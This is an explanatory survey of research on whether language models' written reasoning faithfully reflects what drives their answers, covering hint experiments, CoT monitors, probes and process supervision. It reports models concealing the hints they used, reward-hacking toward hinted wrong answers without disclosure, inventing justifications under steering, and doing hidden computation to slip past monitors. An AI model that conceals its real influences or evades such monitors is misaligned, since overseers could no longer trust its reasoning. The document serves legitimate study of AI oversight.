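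In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. They kept each question the same and changed the reasoning in four ways, mostly using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.
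- **Added mistakes.** One problem said that 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model carried on from the mistake to 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.
- **Paraphrase.** A language model reworded the reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the original wording didn't contain a useful hidden code.
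- **Filler text.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from having more text to compute over.

How much the answers depended on the written reasoning had little relation to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the answers depended on those steps more than in any other set except the algebra problems.

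Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often the answer changed when the model was allowed to reason. On six of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both the larger and the smaller models did. People often cite only the drop among larger models, as evidence that they are less faithful. The smaller models gained little or nothing from reasoning, and the larger ones could often answer without it. On addition problems, where the researchers controlled the difficulty, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. So this measure partly reflects whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, which is separate from whether it gives an honest account.

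### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

The best-known hint experiment is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's open-weight R1, with six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given the same answer before, a visual pattern, metadata attached to the question, grading code that revealed the expected answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

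Averaged over the six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more worrying kinds, such as the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

Mention rates also tended to be lower on harder questions. A hint is just as easy to use on a hard question, even though the question gives a model more reason to write things down. A model that can't solve a chemistry problem can still copy the answer letter a professor recommends, and it may then write a long argument for that answer.

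Chen and colleagues expected training on harder tasks to raise the mention rate, because the model would have to rely more on its chain of thought. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems with outcome supervision. The mention rate rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another. Despite much more training, it then levelled off at 28% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 20% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

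They also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, a form of reward hacking. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one medical example, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length that fish is correct without mentioning the hint. A reader who took that argument as the explanation for the answer would be misled, although one who knew the subject could still see that the argument was bad.

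### Newer and open-weight models

Young's *Lie to Me* tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. A text hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. The overall mention rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference between models; two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

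Models also mentioned some kinds of hint more often than others. They mentioned their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, the grading system in 77.7% and the unauthorised access in 79.4%.

R1 was in both experiments, and it mentioned the hints at a rate of 74.8% in Young's, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young's likely reasons for the difference are that the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge counted more things as a mention. For example, Young's hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, while Anthropic's left the decision to the model. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that reasoning models became more open between 2025 and 2026.

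Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model only questions it could usually answer correctly without help. A model's score was the share of all questions on which it chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that answer by chance when there was no hint. With simple hints, all eleven models scored above zero, from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. These scores can't be compared with the mention rates above, because a model that rarely follows hints scores low even if it never mentions them. Following hints and mentioning them were largely separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was in the middle of the group for mentioning them, while GPT-5.5 followed them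 only moderately often and mentioned them least.

The less often a model mentions what influenced it, the less a recipient can conclude when its reasoning leaves out a possible influence. Suppose the shop left last year's tariff in the agent's folder and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent took its prices from it. Suppose also that the reasoning would never mention the old tariff unless the agent had used it. If the agent mentions such influences 25% of the time, finding no mention lowers the probability only to 43%. If it mentions them 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. The shop rarely knows the rate for its own agent and kind of task, so it would do better to check the log to see whether the agent opened the file.

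### What counts as a mention

Every mention rate depends on a person, or more often a program, judging whether a piece of reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for 38 text patterns gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the patterns didn't catch raised the rate to 82.6%. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint was a reason for the answer gave 69.7%.

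The methods disagreed most about cases where a professor suggested an answer. The list with the panel found a mention in 97.3% of those cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. In a typical disputed case, a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The text patterns count this as a mention, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't because the reasoning presents the professor's view as incidental.

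The better method depends on what the reader wants. A bare mention is enough to warn a reader that the professor's opinion was there and might have had an effect, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B. In these cases the model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim that it reached B independently is probably false.

The choice of method also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve when judged by the list and panel but seventh when judged by Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human judgments to compare the methods with. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) used much looser text patterns than Young's. It counted phrases such as "note that" and "observe" as acknowledging a hint, so a model that wrote "note that the triangle has a right angle" would have been counted as acknowledging one.

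Which text the recipient sees also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, using the same twelve models. Across 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4%, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the chains of thought contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did.

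Searching for keywords is crude because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and a long chain of thought has more chances to contain them than a short answer. Still, the gap is too large to ignore. When the full reasoning mentions a hint, a customer who gets only the final answer from one of these models would usually find no sign of it. The experiment did not test whether a summary of the reasoning would still mention the hint.

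### Influences that arrive through tools

Hint experiments normally put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from files, emails and web pages that they open with tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hint's location matters, using 15 open-weight models.

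The researchers asked a model for help with questions that have no single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave it information about the user's preferences. This information came from the user's message or a tool, and was either a plain summary of the user's politics or material such as emails or a browser history from which the model had to infer them. The researchers then took the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to fit the answer to it. This test is stricter than checking for a mention of the preference, because the reasoning can refer to the user's politics without stating that the model is tailoring its answer to them.

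All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from user message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning didn't reliably reduce the drop. A second judge from another company gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main findings, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

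This is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's reasoning, because the reasoning is least likely to include the influences that are hardest for the user to know about. A trace log would show that the agent had read the user's emails, but not whether they affected the answer.

### Is a complete account too much to ask?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), argues that people conclude too much from experiments like Turpin's and Lanham's. A decision can depend on a huge number of factors, and nobody expects a person to explain them all, because the person may not know some of them and writing out the rest could take a very long explanation. On this view, it is unreasonable to distrust a model's reasoning in general because it leaves something out.

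The post also objects to the test in which researchers add mistakes to a model's reasoning. Suppose an experimenter asks you which language people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control in time to answer. If you say "French", you are right, but the experimenter records your reasoning as unfaithful because your answer doesn't follow from it. A model that can already answer an easy question correctly is in the same position when researchers put a mistake in its reasoning. More questions are easy for larger models, which would explain why the largest models in Lanham's study depended less on their written reasoning.

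As nostalgebraist points out, an answer can be independent of the written reasoning even when that reasoning is accurate. If a model works out an easy answer before it writes anything, its explanation may correctly describe that earlier computation, even though editing the explanation wouldn't change the answer. Conversely, an answer could depend on the text through a hidden code, in which case the readable argument wouldn't explain the answer.

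These objections are stronger against Lanham's interventions than against the hint experiment. In the hint experiment, the model writes all of its own reasoning, and it gave a different answer without the factor it leaves out, so that factor isn't just one of thousands of small ones. The explanation is more than incomplete, as it would be if a person copied an exam answer from a note and then wrote a page of chemistry to justify it.

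Even so, a written account can leave out a hint without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that equating omission with falsehood assumes a model's computation can be neatly written out as a series of steps. For example, a hint might make a model examine option C more closely and find a real argument for it. The reasoning would then describe steps that did lead to the answer and omit only what prompted them. The mention rate counts this as the same failure as an invented justification.

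METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad, a tool that a model uses when a task needs memory or planning, and asking whether it contains enough to detect the behaviour one is worried about. METR therefore cares more about monitorability than about faithfulness. The reasoning should be most useful when the model can't carry out the behaviour without writing its reasoning down, which is the working-memory argument that Korbak and colleagues made.

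### Hints that a model has to work out

The usual hints are a poor test of that argument because a model can use them without writing anything down. METR checked this by showing models three of Anthropic's hints and asking what answer each pointed to, with no reasoning allowed. Every model identified the answer almost every time. The hint experiment therefore shows how models deal with influences they can act on without writing out any reasoning, but not whether a model could carry out a long calculation or a complicated plan without leaving signs of it in the text. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its account of the work.

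METR therefore made the clues harder. Some of its 131 clues gave the answer directly, and others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems with whole-number answers, so that guessing would almost never succeed. For each model, it kept only problems that the model had failed to solve in ten attempts. A correct answer was then strong evidence that the model had used the clue.

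Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not have worked out the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The model may have solved the problem properly even in those three.

This result uses a more lenient definition of faithfulness than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Anthropic's definition counts this reasoning as unfaithful because it misstates where the numbers came from. METR's lenient definition counts it as faithful because it includes all the steps. Under the strict definition, METR's models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues. So when a model has to write out its steps to complete a task, a reader can expect to find those steps, but not necessarily a true statement of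 why the model took them.

METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect that a model had used a clue when given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written work, which models often failed to mention. When a model can't solve a problem but suddenly produces the right answer, its reasoning tends to look wrong even if it never refers to a clue.

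Those rates would be less impressive where cheating is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, the detector would correctly flag about 99 of 10,000 runs and wrongly flag about 376, so about four in five flags would be false. The test was also easier than real use. The runs with clues involved problems the model couldn't solve and the runs without clues involved problems it could, so the detector may have picked up on that difference. Models often ignored the clues, so METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to use them. METR expects that simple influences, such as flattery or an applicant's sex in a CV review, may leave nothing to detect.

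Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Google's Gemini models in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and Dhoot and colleagues repeated their experiment on the eleven models described above. In a simplified example of the complex hint, letters stand for numbers, starting with A = 0, and the model has to add X and D and take the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. Most models followed complex hints without showing the calculation about as often as they would have chosen the same answer by chance. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 38 percentage points above chance with simple hints to 5 with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it nearly always showed the calculation.

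The experiment doesn't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't work it out silently or because it became less willing to use the hint once it had to write out the calculation. Ability can't fully explain what models write, since they often showed their working even for hints they could solve without it. This helps readers, but they can rely on it less than if the models needed to show their working, because training could remove the habit.

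Models also differ in which tasks they need to work out in writing. Most of the eleven needed to write to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without writing. Most models solved some simple logic puzzles without writing, while gpt-oss-120b needed to write. Testing one model therefore doesn't establish which tasks another can do without writing.

Newer models may also be able to do more reasoning that their text doesn't show. Lanham's dots gave no benefit in 2023, but *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that many of 13 more recent models became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points, when meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, was placed between the question and the answer. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition while doing its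 main task just as accurately, and nothing in the text showed the extra work.

The gains varied with the task and the filler, and some filler made results worse. In one test the benefit remained even when the filler could not draw on the question, so it can't always have come from silent work on the problem. Ordinary written reasoning helped far more than filler. Writing out the steps is therefore still useful for long tasks, but models can do more without writing than the 2023 experiments suggested.

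## Measurements of what the written reasoning does

Hint experiments detect only the influences that researchers plant. To study ordinary questions, researchers can interrupt a model partway through its reasoning and see how the answer changes, or they can read its internal activity as it writes. These methods test whether the text affects the answer and when the answer stops changing. A recipient needs to know both before treating the written reasoning as the process that produced the answer.

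### Restarting the model from each step

To measure how much a step matters, Du and colleagues return a model to a point in a finished response and let it continue afresh 50 times. The share of continuations that end in the original final answer is an estimate of V(s), the chance of reaching that answer from s, where s is the question plus the reasoning so far. Q(s,a) is the same chance once the model has also written its next step, a. The importance of the step is the difference:

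A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In one response to a competition geometry problem, the model checks for a mistake twice, in two sentences that are worded almost alike. It first checks the problem setup, then the coordinates of point A. The first check does not change the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, so its importance is 0. The second finds a wrong sign in the position of a point and raises the chance from about 52% to 94%, so its importance is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

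Fifty continuations give a rough estimate of the chance, and comparing two such estimates reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Du and colleagues therefore pool neighbouring steps where the chance stays level. They call a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In their smallest model's responses, only about 2% of steps met that standard.

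A step with an importance of zero may still be necessary. If the postage agent nearly always adds the fuel surcharge eventually, the chance of a correct price is already high before that step, so the step scores close to zero even though the price would be wrong without it. The same caution applies to a broader finding by Du and colleagues. When they switched on a small model's long reasoning mode, the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But the continuations include fresh reasoning, so the figure shows only that the model was likely to solve them, possibly by writing the solution out.

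Altering a single step can also make it look less important than it is. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that such changes often had no effect, because chains of thought are redundant and the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

### Finding the important steps by reading

Du and colleagues also asked language models with up to 32 billion parameters to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The best model did better than chance, but scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training models for this task helped, mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the half percent of steps that the stronger trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% of those in wrong responses were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% of those in correct responses.

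Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, and a critic can learn to flag such steps. Even so, the result is awkward for someone reading the reasoning to decide whether to trust it. The text helps more with finding where a wrong solution went wrong than with finding what made a right one work, and the reader doesn't yet know whether the solution is right.

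These results come from mathematics problems and from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with long reasoning switched off. The readers were also language models, so a mathematician might do better.

In restarts on 100 everyday moral dilemmas, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. When the question included a hint suggesting a verdict, the model nearly always agreed with it, and only 15% of responses had such a step. Even a sentence that mentioned the hint usually made no difference, so a model can disclose an influence in text that has no effect on its answer.

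### The point where the answer settles

The truncation test that Lanham and colleagues used takes less compute. It makes the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied it to three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science questions, keeping only responses in which the reasoning had clearly helped. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually rose in one jump, and the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence that produces the largest rise the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

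They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems, adding or subtracting up to five:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more, although the test exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the earlier text, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later steps to help it recover, but they left the earlier text intact when they altered the later text. Heavy damage to the later text still changed the answer in 28% of runs.

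Much of the text after the boundary consists of doubts and rechecks, and Scalena and colleagues conclude that these have little influence on the answer. This follows partly from their method. If a recheck had changed the answer, the boundary would have come later, so the rechecks after the boundary are all ones that left the answer unchanged. A model might still have changed its answer if one of these rechecks had found a mistake. But a paragraph that begins "Wait, let me verify" doesn't show that the answer was still undecided at that point.

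### Reading the answer from internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict things from those numbers, such as the model's final answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader of the text can, the model may be writing out a deliberation that it has already finished. Researchers call such text performative.

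In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At many points in each response, they compared three predictions of the final answer: one from a probe, one from forcing the model to answer immediately, and one from a language model that had read only the text so far. They used MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and the harder GPQA, whose questions take several steps to work out.

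On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. Boppana and colleagues scored this mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved during a response. A score near zero means that the text became informative at the same rate as the activations. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text and activations still became informative at different rates on hard questions. Some of the early gap may arise because the reader was instructed to give no prediction when the text was unclear.

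Two of R1's responses illustrate the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had assigned over 90% confidence to the final answer from the beginning. Asked about a line of Python code, R1 first leaned towards the answer for Python 2. Partway through, it wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

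Much of the later text was also unnecessary for getting the answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it generated 68% less text on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy.

Visible changes of mind are moderately better evidence of real uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater* reports in its abstract that they occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in confidence, but its counts support a weaker claim. In R1's MMLU responses, they occurred in 2.0 of every 100 steps when the probe was highly confident throughout, and in 4.5 of every 100 steps otherwise. They also didn't reliably occur near shifts in the probe's prediction. For R1 on MMLU, they were about twice as common after a shift, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA and changed with the size of the window used. A reader who sees one in R1's reasoning can therefore infer that the model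 was probably less confident in that answer than in others, but not that its answer changed at that sentence.

### Choices readable before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents choose between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They trained probes to predict this choice from the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first word of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. Their predictions at this point matched their predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

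To test whether this early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the difference between the average activations before tool calls and those before other replies. They added or subtracted this difference while the model ran, a technique called steering. They report that steering reversed the model's choice about calling a tool in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering in an unrelated direction reversed no choices.

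The reasoning often contained a justification for the new choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the steered responses. On one set of tasks, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call.

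This is strong evidence that a model can write a fluent justification for a choice it was steered into, but weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so they didn't isolate the effect of the model's activity before the first word. Steering also worked better on Qwen3-4B when the model reasoned first. In one comparison, steering produced new tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without, which suggests that the written reasoning helped steering change the model's action.

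### What a probe cannot prove

A probe that predicts a choice may be detecting something other than a decision. For example, if no available tool fits a request, a tool call is less likely, and a probe could detect the mismatch before the model has decided. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that may act or abstain, therefore compared its probes with a baseline that used only text. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes still did no better than the baseline, scoring 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.63. At the end they scored 0.976, but by then the model had written out its explanation, and its activations may simply have contained information from that text. If a probe agrees with the stated reason only at the end, that is poor evidence that the reason existed before the model wrote it.

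A probe may also be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the name about to appear 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model had chosen that candidate when it was only about to mention it.

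In a further experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The next name switched in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%. A probe can therefore read a signal that controls what the model writes next but has almost no effect on its final answer.

This objection doesn't overturn the results from *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with the same type of probe that Boppana and colleagues used, the final answer was easier to read than the next option, even before the text had mentioned any option. They couldn't determine why the two experiments gave different results, because the model, the task and the probe had all changed. Being able to read the final answer doesn't establish when the model committed to it, because a prediction can be accurate when the model leans strongly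 towards an answer that later reasoning could still change.

A failed probe also does not prove that the information is missing. Boppana and colleagues first tried a simple probe that used one position in the text at a time, and it predicted R1's answers with 32% accuracy, close to guessing. A probe that combined many positions reached 88% on the same responses.

### Through the text or around it

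Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning or bypasses it. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning settles the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
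- **Completeness:** someone who has the reasoning learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero, where I measures shared information. The reasoning screens off the prompt, just as a complete argument screens off the standing of the expert who gives it.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning would change the answer.

Completeness adds less than it seems to, because reasoning that settles the answer entirely is automatically complete. By definition, I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C), and neither entropy can be negative, so the shared information can't exceed H(A | C), which is zero when the reasoning settles the answer. The model that followed a hint to the answer "fish", for example, wrote a long argument that fish causes cancer. That argument settles the answer, and changing it might well have changed the model's answer, so it could meet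 all three conditions without mentioning the hint. The account tests whether an influence passes through the text, but a reader may still be unable to tell where the influence came from.

Jia and colleagues estimate these properties by hiding parts of the text from the model, or by calculating how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. They checked the estimates on two models, which acknowledged hints in 89.4% and 54.3% of the relevant cases. The sensitivity measures and the entropy measure ranked the model that acknowledged hints more often as more faithful, but a measure of necessity that hid the reasoning ranked it as less faithful. This is weak validation, because with only two models any single measure had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

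These measurements take more than reading the text, but they may detect problems that a reader would miss. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on how a model's activations develop while it reasons. Across five data sets, the classifier told faithful from unfaithful reasoning by Qwen3 with 74.9% accuracy, weighting both kinds equally. A language model that judged only the text averaged 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, so only the developer could run it on a closed commercial model.

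### When the text does the work

The content of the reasoning usually matters to some degree. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested this by replacing a model's reasoning about a question with reasoning of about the same length that it had written for a different question. The swap made the original answer less likely on average for every model tested, which should not have happened if the text only gave the model more room for silent computation. Irrelevant reasoning may also mislead a model, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much the original reasoning helped.

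The written reasoning contributes most to the answer when the question is hard for the particular model. Du and colleagues found the fewest responses with a consequential step on the easiest mathematics sets, and R1's text and activations improved together on GPQA but not on MMLU. Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models from the same family on MMLU and found that the answer was easiest to read at the outset in the largest model, while accuracy in the smallest was close to guessing. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family had a stronger effect than difficulty on how much text came after the answer had settled.

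Written reasoning can misrepresent when a model reached its answer, even when the reasoning improves that answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when the correct answer became prominent in a model's activations with when it first appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps, and agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most. Agreement ranged from 91% for one model on logic problems to 4% for another on planning problems. The method counts the text as having reached the answer as soon as the answer appears, even if the model is only considering it. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that replacing text written after the answer had settled barely changed accuracy.

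In the postage example, the most useful reasoning to check is any calculation the agent could not easily have done without writing it out, such as combining a weight band, a zone and a surcharge, because an error there is likely to affect the price. If the agent later writes that it rechecked everything and found no problem, that paragraph may have had no effect on the program. The shop would learn more by recalculating a few prices itself.

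## Training studies: how the value of visible reasoning changes

How much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning depends partly on what the developer rewarded in training. The model that wrote down a hypotenuse of 16 and still answered 30 cm would get full marks under outcome supervision, but would lose marks for the line with the 16 under process supervision. Outcome supervision takes little human effort wherever a program can check the answers, while process supervision needs someone to read the steps.

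Developers often use such marks to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the marks and can then score new solutions by itself. They can use its scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and is trained to favor the ones that earn higher rewards.

### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. One version of a 70-billion-parameter model learned to imitate solutions that people had written, which counts as process supervision because the model learned every step. Another version started from five worked examples and then learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Each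 version made 96 attempts at every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. People then looked for wrong steps in 200 of each system's solutions that had right answers.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answer | Wrong step among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
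| Outcome | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two methods look almost equally good when judged by their answers alone. But with a majority vote, about one in five (19.8%) of the outcome-trained model's right answers came with a wrong step, compared with about one in nine for the other model. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

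One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out 6 masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues picked this as an especially bad case, but it shows that checking only the final answer can miss faulty reasoning.

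The reward model in the table was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with people's marks on the steps more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels (77%). When Uesato and colleagues used this kind of reward model to train the outcome-supervised version, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, by contrast, could score well by manipulating its users.

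### A larger test of process supervision

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more human marking. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and a reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. The model scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct, so one doubtful step could greatly lower the score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

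When this reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. It did better than majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

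The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which could explain some of the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still gave better results. Outcome supervision also worked better when the large model judged whether a solution was right than when a program compared final answers, because the program gave full credit to right answers with bad reasoning. The advantage of process supervision grew with the amount of data, which may be why Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final answers.

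OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented process supervision as a way to train a model directly to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiment did not test this, because Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores. They showed that marking individual steps helps to choose between solutions, but not what happens to a model's reasoning when the model is trained on those marks.

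Their method also shows that a model that grades reasoning steps misses some errors. They deliberately sent labellers the wrong solutions that their current reward model rated most highly, because these contained errors it had missed. In the smaller experiments, concentrating on such solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

### What developers reward now

Much of the skill of current reasoning models comes from outcome supervision. A program checks final answers or runs tests, and training reinforces whatever text led to success, whether or not a person could learn anything from it. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* calls it a "happy accident" that models still mostly reason in a way people can understand.

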